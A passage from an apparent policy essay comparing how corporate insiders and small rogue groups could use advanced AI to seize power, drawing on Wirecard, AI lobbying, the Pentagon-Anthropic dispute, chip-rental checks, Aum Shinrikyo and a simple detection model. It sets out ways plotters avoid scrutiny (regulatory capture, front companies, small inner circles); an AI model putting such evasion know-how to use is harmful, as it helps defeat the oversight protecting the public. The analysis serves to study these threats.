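Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, acted against Wirecard's critics in 2019. In February it banned investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, which it had never done for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists. Wirecard had helped to bring this about by having its lawyers tell prosecutors in Munich that reporters were trying to extort money from the company. The prosecutors passed the allegation to BaFin shortly before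 the ban.

Nearly 17 months after the January article, Wirecard admitted that its auditor, EY, could not confirm that €1.9 billion of the company's cash existed. It filed for insolvency a week later. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists that September.

Wirecard acted deliberately, and BaFin did what the company wanted, so the case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard. But other factors contributed. BaFin treated the parent company as a technology business and believed it had full authority only over Wirecard's bank. Many Germans also saw Wirecard as a rare national success under attack from foreign speculators. Angela Merkel, then chancellor, promoted Wirecard's plans on a visit to China in September 2019, seven months after the Singapore raid.

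A government that considers a frontier developer essential to its rivalry with another country might protect it as Germany protected Wirecard. If the regulator treated reporters and whistleblowers as saboteurs, it would do more harm than by doing nothing, because it would discourage the people best placed to expose a plot. Germany's protection did not extend abroad, though. The newspaper was British, and the police who raided Wirecard's offices were Singaporean.

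### Influence over AI policy

Wei and colleagues provide an early account of how AI companies try to influence US policy. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 specialists in government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees identified political agenda-setting as an important channel in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, control of information in nine, and donations and gifts in only four.

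Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of them thought regulation could hardly keep out newcomers when a training run already cost a billion dollars.

This differs from Stigler's prediction that powerful industries will seek to control entry. The state laws that apply only to large developers do not fit his prediction either, since they leave small companies largely alone. For frontier AI, rules too weak to expose an insider are a more likely sign of capture than rules that shut out rivals. But the interviews are old, and the interviewees gave their impressions of influence that mostly happens in private.

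Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to be more systematic. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared for its relevance to the subject, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around three international AI summits. The most common argument for leaving AI companies alone, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

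The number 249 is easy to misread. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in 3% of the Reuters reports. The researchers counted companies' disregard for existing law as a mechanism of capture, even if no regulator changed its behaviour. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, and Carpenter and Moss would probably regard most of its entries as reasons to investigate.

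US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and a company could in theory overwhelm officials with technical material that only its own experts understand. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, using AI models to extract the sources each comment cited and checking samples by hand. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every source businesses cited. The first column adjusts for the length of the comments.

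| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses cited less evidence than every group except individuals, so they do not seem to be overwhelming agencies with research. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave detailed legal arguments to them.

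Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. But a comment is the most public way to approach an agency, and a company with something to hide would choose a private meeting. The number of citations also doesn't measure whether commenters got the rules they wanted. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters influence final rules more than others do.

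### What the companies spend

AI developers have entered politics quickly. In disclosure filings, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, reported about $24 million in 2024. According to Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

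Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Filings with the Federal Election Commission later showed that Brockman and his wife had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

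These sums are small for the companies. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in $20 million in a little over five hours. A large developer can spend on this scale openly and legally, while a rogue group would draw attention to itself by doing so. The law requires disclosure of the payment but not of any understanding that came with it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

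An outside auditor with wide access could see things that no current US law requires a developer to show anyone. How useful the auditor is depends largely on who chooses and pays it. Enron paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. A board committee would be a more useful check on a junior executive than on a founder who controls the board.

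The accord could also weaken the case for binding rules. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried in 2024 that companies' voluntary commitments were setting the agenda for regulation, because the commitments gave legislators a ready-made standard and the impression that somebody was being careful. The accord carries few legal risks for the companies. But nobody has shown that Congress would have passed a stronger law without it, so it is not yet proof of regulatory capture.

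### When a government uses scrutiny to make a company obey

Regulators can also be too hostile, or hostile for the wrong reasons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, after a deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon confirmed the designation in early March.

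The designation can exclude a company from military contracts and prevent other contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. Congress wrote the underlying law for cases in which an adversary might sabotage or secretly alter a military system, but the dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

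The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. Concern about insiders is a reason to take that argument seriously, since an executive who can dictate how an army uses its AI has considerable power over that army. But the government could have simply bought from another company, and it did reach an agreement with OpenAI within hours, yet it also punished the company that had refused.

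Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law while it considered the case. The courts gave Anthropic partial protection, but only after the order had taken effect.

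Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that it could face disproportionate enforcement. Outsiders will find such a claim hard to judge, because an agency may have good grounds for an investigation and still choose its target for political reasons. The FTC sent its October demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some evidence that it did not single out Anthropic. A guilty executive could exploit the difficulty of judging such claims by dismissing a genuine investigation as persecution.

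Any authority strong enough to take a model away from a plotting executive could also force an honest one to hand it over. A head of state can openly demand loyal AI systems. He may also control the agencies that investigate developers and buy from them, which would let him punish a refusal severely. Stronger scrutiny could therefore reduce the danger from company insiders while increasing the danger from officials. To limit both dangers, the people who can punish a company would need to answer to courts and legislatures that the head of state does not control.

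### Many watchers, and one federal law

A natural reply to fears of capture is that no company can capture everybody. Stigler noted that politics admits "powerful outsiders to the industry's councils". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others whose work AI threatens. It opposes creating such a regulator partly because these groups might capture it, but their opposition would also make it harder for developers to get their way. Developers also disagree with one another, as the political spending by Anthropic and by Leading the Future's backers shows.

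Federal efforts to override state AI laws are a good test of this reply. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz was among those who wanted a single national approach. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

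President Trump tried again in December with an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept those laws. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state regulation, which overstates its effect, because a president cannot repeal a state's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

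The reply has held up well so far. States kept their powers because governors and prosecutors of both parties wanted to keep them, whatever they thought of AI. But New York's law shows how companies can influence policy without winning in Washington. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and the governor negotiated the maximum fines down to $1 million and $3 million. Policy moved in the direction the industry wanted, but the public may not have lost much, because even the original fines were small for companies of this size.

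The number of watchers protects the public only if they can fail separately. Suppose there are six, and a company has an even chance of neutralising each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it neutralises all six is:

0.5⁶ = 0.016, or 1.6%

Now suppose there is also a one-in-five chance of a single event that disables all of them together:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.016) = 0.21, or 21%

The probabilities are invented, but they show why shared weaknesses matter more than the number of watchers. For example, a federal law overriding state laws could remove several reporting regimes at once. The president also chooses the heads of the SEC, the FTC, the Justice Department and the Pentagon, so a company he favours might have less to fear from all four. Reporters, foreign governments, state attorneys general and a Congress led by the other party are less exposed to pressure from the president.

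Most of those more independent watchers are better at finding out what companies do than at stopping it. If only two of the six could halt a developer, a company would have a 25% chance of neutralising both if they failed independently, and a 40% chance if there were also the same one-in-five chance of a common failure. A company would therefore gain most by weakening the few bodies that can intervene, even if the others kept watching.

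## What a small rogue group escapes, and how the two compare

A rogue group has little need to capture these watchers, because most of them would never look at it. Twelve people with a stolen model have no shares to register, so they file no accounts with the SEC and no underwriter reads their contracts. They can buy a business for up to $133.9 million without telling the antitrust agencies. The state AI laws cover developers only if they do a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations, which the group could not afford. No reporter covers the group full-time, and no senator sends it questions. A leak is also unlikely because so few people know the secret.

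A small rogue group still faces the police. In the United States, agreeing to overthrow the government by force is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, so prosecutors don't have to wait for an attempt. Stealing the model would be another crime. FBI agents may make basic inquiries about a group without evidence that it has broken the law, and they may use informants.

Informants can be very effective against a group that recruits strangers. In March 2020 a man joined a Michigan militia to practise shooting, heard members talk about killing police officers, and told the authorities. He stayed in the group as an FBI informant, and that October the FBI arrested several men over a plot to kidnap the state's governor. Juries convicted some of the accused and acquitted others, whose lawyers argued that the FBI had encouraged the plot. A dozen old friends who recruited nobody would be harder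 to infiltrate, as would a chief executive's inner circle.

### Customer checks by chip and cloud sellers

To use AI on a large scale, the group must buy or rent chips. Chip and cloud sellers have much narrower duties than US banks, which must verify who opens an account, report cash transactions above $10,000 and report payments that look suspicious.

A US company needs a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to certain countries, or to supply foreign buyers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Sanctions forbid dealings with other named people and companies. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that exporters already check their customers because of these rules. By January 2026 the department had also made such checks a condition of chip export licences, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a post by VOVE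 ID, which has a commercial interest in identity checks.

The Entity List restricts buyers by name, so a listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on it. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. It then suspended this rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). KPMG's *U.S. BIS suspends expansion of end-user controls* (2025) notes that the department could prolong the suspension.

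Cloud companies may one day face a broader duty. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). Blank Rome compares the required records with those that banks keep. Cloud companies would also have to report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the rule as unfinished, and VOVE ID still described it as pending some time after January 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

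The export rules and the cloud proposal are aimed at foreign buyers. A group of Americans renting chips in Ohio from an American company would pass through almost none of these checks. The cloud company would want to know that they could pay, and might ask more if the order were large. Training a model at California's threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, the bill would be:

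70 million × $2.50 = $175 million

The seller would want to meet anyone who ordered that many chips. A group that stole a finished model would need far fewer, and could rent them from several companies at once. But it could run only a small number of copies. Forethought thinks that by 2030 leading companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of human-level systems.

### Aum Shinrikyo

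The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented example of a private group that gathered money, equipment and scientists for an attack on a state. It released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed its imprisoned leaders for CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). The revised edition, *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), adds further interviews. Aum had no AI, but like the rogue group considered here, it had to acquire things without alerting the authorities.

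Aum began in 1984 as a yoga studio. Danzig and colleagues count about 1,300 members in July 1987 and 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* gives a figure of about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts Aum's assets at about $4.3 million in 1989 and more than $1 billion in 1995.

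Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, first sought power legally. The group ran 25 candidates for parliament in February 1990 and lost badly. Asahara received 1,783 votes. Within months he ordered his followers to make a biological weapon.

By then Aum had legal protection. Tokyo's government had at first refused to register it as a religious corporation because parents complained that it was taking their children. Followers confronted officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and the city registered Aum in August 1989. Registration brought tax breaks and barred the authorities from investigating Aum's "religious activities or doctrine". Police could still pursue crimes, but Japanese officials and experts told the Senate subcommittee's staff that the law and the government's reluctance to investigate religions made this difficult or even impossible in practice.

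Over the next five years, outsiders repeatedly came across evidence of Aum's crimes.

| Date | What outsiders found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | A lawyer for members' families vanished with his wife and baby, and an Aum badge lay in their home | Police made no arrests |
| Autumn 1990 | Aum had bought land fraudulently | Police arrested three leaders but did not discover the weapons work |
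| Mid-1993 | Neighbours complained of a foul smell from a building where Aum was trying to spread anthrax | Police took samples, which nobody tested until after the subway attack |
| September 1993 | Australian customs officers found acid in containers marked as hand soap | A court fined two members about $1,750 each |
| April 1994 | Lawyers told police that Asahara was preaching about sarin | Police did not watch the group |
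| June 1994 | Sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a case against Aum | Suspicion first fell on a local resident |
| July 1994 | A strange smell spread from Aum's main compound | Aum kept the police out, and they did not pursue the matter |

Lawyers went to the police again in September 1994, according to Hirata (2001), one of the group. Police raided Aum's buildings on 22 March 1995, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. That was more than five years after the lawyer disappeared and 268 days after the Matsumoto attack. Kakimi, a senior police official at the time, later said in an interview, "I still wonder if we could not have decided sooner on the search" (available as Cult Education Institute, *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*).

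Foreign intelligence services did no better. Aum had offices in New York and Moscow, and its members had bought a military helicopter in Russia, yet no US agency had considered the group dangerous. A counterterrorism officer told the Senate subcommittee's staff that "they simply were not on anybody's radar screen".

The table makes the failure look more obvious than it was. Officials saw these events one at a time, in different cities and countries, among complaints about groups that turned out to be harmless. Danzig and colleagues found Aum's intentions and abilities hard to reconstruct even with the leaders' help, and they warn against expecting too much of intelligence services. The case is also famous because the police were late, and plots that police stop early leave much less to study.

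Although the policing of Aum was weak, Danzig and colleagues conclude that even intermittent or merely expected investigation greatly hindered its weapons work. After the land-fraud arrests in 1990, Aum's leaders expected a raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not resume serious biological work until 1992. After the smell of July 1994, they destroyed the truck they had used to spray sarin in Matsumoto, which may be why they used punctured plastic bags in the subway.

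Secrecy also hindered Aum's weapons work. A small inner circle did most of it, which made the secret easier to keep but cut Aum off from people with the skills it lacked. Advanced AI could lessen this problem for a rogue group by supplying expertise without adding another person who might expose the plan, much as it could for a chief executive who replaced his engineers with AI.

Once the police moved against Aum, they did so on a scale that would be hard to imagine against a large company. By early September they had carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 members, the Senate subcommittee's staff found. A court later took away Aum's religious status. In 2021 Japan's Public Security Examination Commission renewed a surveillance order on its successor groups for the seventh time, according to *Aum Shinrikyo* (2022), a page by PSIA, the country's security intelligence agency. No hospital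 or army depended on Aum, so the government could break it up without disrupting anyone else's work.

### Buying through a business

Aum's purchases attracted attention when they were hard to explain. In August 1993 it asked Zygo, a Connecticut company, for a laser measuring system that cost about $103,000 and could also measure plutonium. Zygo became suspicious, contacted export licensing officials and did not complete the sale. In early 1995 another company spent about two weeks discussing a $450,000 laser with Aum and trying to find out what it was for.

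Other sellers asked fewer questions. A New Hampshire company sold Aum about $32,000 of air-filter material in 1994. An Oregon company shipped it chemistry software after a telephone call and an order. Some of the other software Aum sought was under export limits, but these applied to countries such as China and not to Japan. The Senate subcommittee's staff pointed out that such limits do nothing about a dangerous group in a friendly country. Today's chip rules have much the same weakness.

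Front companies helped Aum pass as an ordinary customer. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), the group used them to buy ingredients in Japan. In Australia it set up two companies and bought a 500,000-acre sheep farm, where it tested sarin on the animals. After customs officers seized its chemicals, its estate agent and its geologist paid cash for replacements from local wholesalers, buying through one of Aum's companies or the agent's own. US officials suspected that Aum was collecting old chip-making equipment so it could pose as a computer manufacturer and import toxic chemicals without drawing attention.

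A frontier developer can order 30,000 chips, hire specialists in hacking or rent another data centre without a front company, because everyone expects it to do such things. Its suppliers see the orders but have no reason to think them odd. A small group that bought the same things would have to explain where the money came from, find a building with enough electricity and persuade a supplier to deal with an unknown customer, and it would create witnesses at each step.

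A rogue group could reduce this difference by founding an AI start-up. Incorporation is cheap, and thousands of honest start-ups also rent chips and keep their plans secret. But running a start-up would expose the group to some scrutiny again. A start-up that raises a lot of money acquires investors and lenders, and one that trains a large enough model eventually passes the thresholds in state law. Staff who believe in the stated business may also ask what the chips are for.

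By 1995 Aum was a registered organisation with thousands of members, tax exemptions and subsidiaries. Roughly a dozen people in its inner circle personally carried out its attacks, while other members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were making. Asahara therefore resembled a corporate insider more than the head of a tiny group. Acquiring assets exposed Aum to customs officers, neighbours and suspicious sellers, but being a legal organisation of some size then gave it an innocent explanation and discouraged the police.

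### A simple model

Nobody has data on attempts to seize power with AI, so all the inputs to the model below are assumptions. The model is an illustration, useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

Suppose that outsiders detect an attempt λ times a year on average, at random moments, and that each detection leads to an intervention with probability r. Interventions then occur at an average rate of λr a year. If the attempt takes T years, the chance that nobody stops it is:

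e^(−λrT)

Insiders already have the assets. A rogue group may never get them, so its chance is also multiplied by a, the probability that it succeeds in acquiring them:

a × e^(−λrT)

For insiders, take λ = 0.6, or one detection every 20 months, and T = 1. For the group, take λ = 0.1, or one detection every ten years, and T = 5, which is about the time between Aum's first work on weapons and the subway attack. Let r be 0.9 for both. In a further case, r is 0.5 for insiders who have captured a regulator, because influence seems to have softened enforcement against ordinary companies.

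| Case | λ | r | T | a | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, no capture | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | – | e^(−0.54) = 0.58 |
| Insiders, with capture | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | – | e^(−0.30) = 0.74 |
| Group certain to get the assets | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | e^(−0.45) = 0.64 |
| Group with a one-in-ten chance of getting them | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 × e^(−0.45) = 0.064 |

If the small rogue group is certain to get the assets, scrutiny leaves insiders with a slightly lower chance of success than the group, 0.58 against 0.64. Insiders need only a fifth as much time, but outsiders are six times as likely to detect them in a given year. With capture, the insiders' chance rises to 0.74, which is higher than the group's.

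With a one-in-ten chance of getting the assets, the group is about nine times less likely than uncaptured insiders to go unstopped. To find how much detection would cancel the insiders' lead, set the two chances equal:

e^(−0.9λ) = 0.064

λ = 2.75 ÷ 0.9 = 3.1

Outsiders would need to detect the insiders about three times a year, five times the assumed rate. If capture had cut r to 0.5, they would need 5.5 detections a year.

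The group overtakes uncaptured insiders only if a, its chance of getting the assets, is above 0.58 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.91. With these numbers, scrutiny cancels the insiders' head start only if that head start is very small.

Aum's history gives some reason to doubt the inputs for the group. Police passed up several chances to act, so r = 0.9 may be too high. Cutting it to 0.5 raises the group's chance to 0.78 if it is certain to have the assets, slightly above that of captured insiders, but to only 0.078 if a is 0.1. The detection rate, λ, matters more. The table of warnings lists seven in less than five years, although none of them told the authorities what Aum was doing. If they counted as full detections and λ were 1, with r still at 0.9, the group's chance would fall to e^(−4.5), or 0.011, even with the assets guaranteed. A group that attracts attention by buying things could do far worse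 than one that steals a model and stays small.

The value of *a* also depends on what the group is trying to get. One in ten may be too low for copying last year's best model and too high for matching everything a frontier developer has.

### What the model leaves out

The formula gives the chance that nobody stops an attempt, which is higher than the chance that it succeeds. Nobody stopped Aum's attempts to spread botulinum toxin in 1990, but they harmed no one because Aum had almost certainly failed to make the toxin. Insiders with better staff and equipment would presumably have fewer technical failures, so the model may understate their lead.

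It also covers only one attempt, although there could be many more rogue groups than frontier developers. If an attempt has a 0.58 chance of going unstopped when insiders make it and 0.064 when a rogue group does, nine rogue groups trying for every circle of insiders would make the expected number of unstopped attempts about the same on each side. Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. This judgement is about who would have the means, and nobody knows how many people outside these positions would try.

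Scrutiny could also deter people from trying. An executive has a fortune and a reputation to lose, and he knows that investors, reporters and prosecutors are interested in him. Members of a group that expects the world to end may not care about such losses. Deterrence also depends on whether earlier crimes had consequences. Bleek thinks the lack of consequences for Aum's early crimes made its leaders bolder, and the Senate staff heard the same from Japanese experts.

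The model assumes that every detection is a fresh chance to intervene. If one captured official could block every intervention, even three detections a year might be too few to cancel the insiders' lead.

People also learn from a detection that stops nothing. Watchers may search harder, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack. The plotters may hide evidence or hurry. Aum's leaders learned that police were planning a raid and ordered the subway attack to disrupt the investigation and gain time. The police had the suspicion and legal power they needed, but two days too late. A regulator that investigates a powerful developer slowly and openly could likewise provoke the attempt it fears.

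Finally, AI could shorten T. Suppose it cut both times tenfold, to about five weeks for insiders and six months for the group, and the other inputs stayed the same. The chance that nobody stops them would rise to 0.95 for uncaptured insiders and 0.96 for a group with the assets guaranteed. Because others would have so little time to intervene, the two would differ almost only in a. If a were still 0.1, outsiders would have to detect the insiders 26 times a year, or once every two weeks, to cancel their lead. In several of the 2026 incidents, the public learned of a breach only after three or four months, well after a five-week attempt would have ended.
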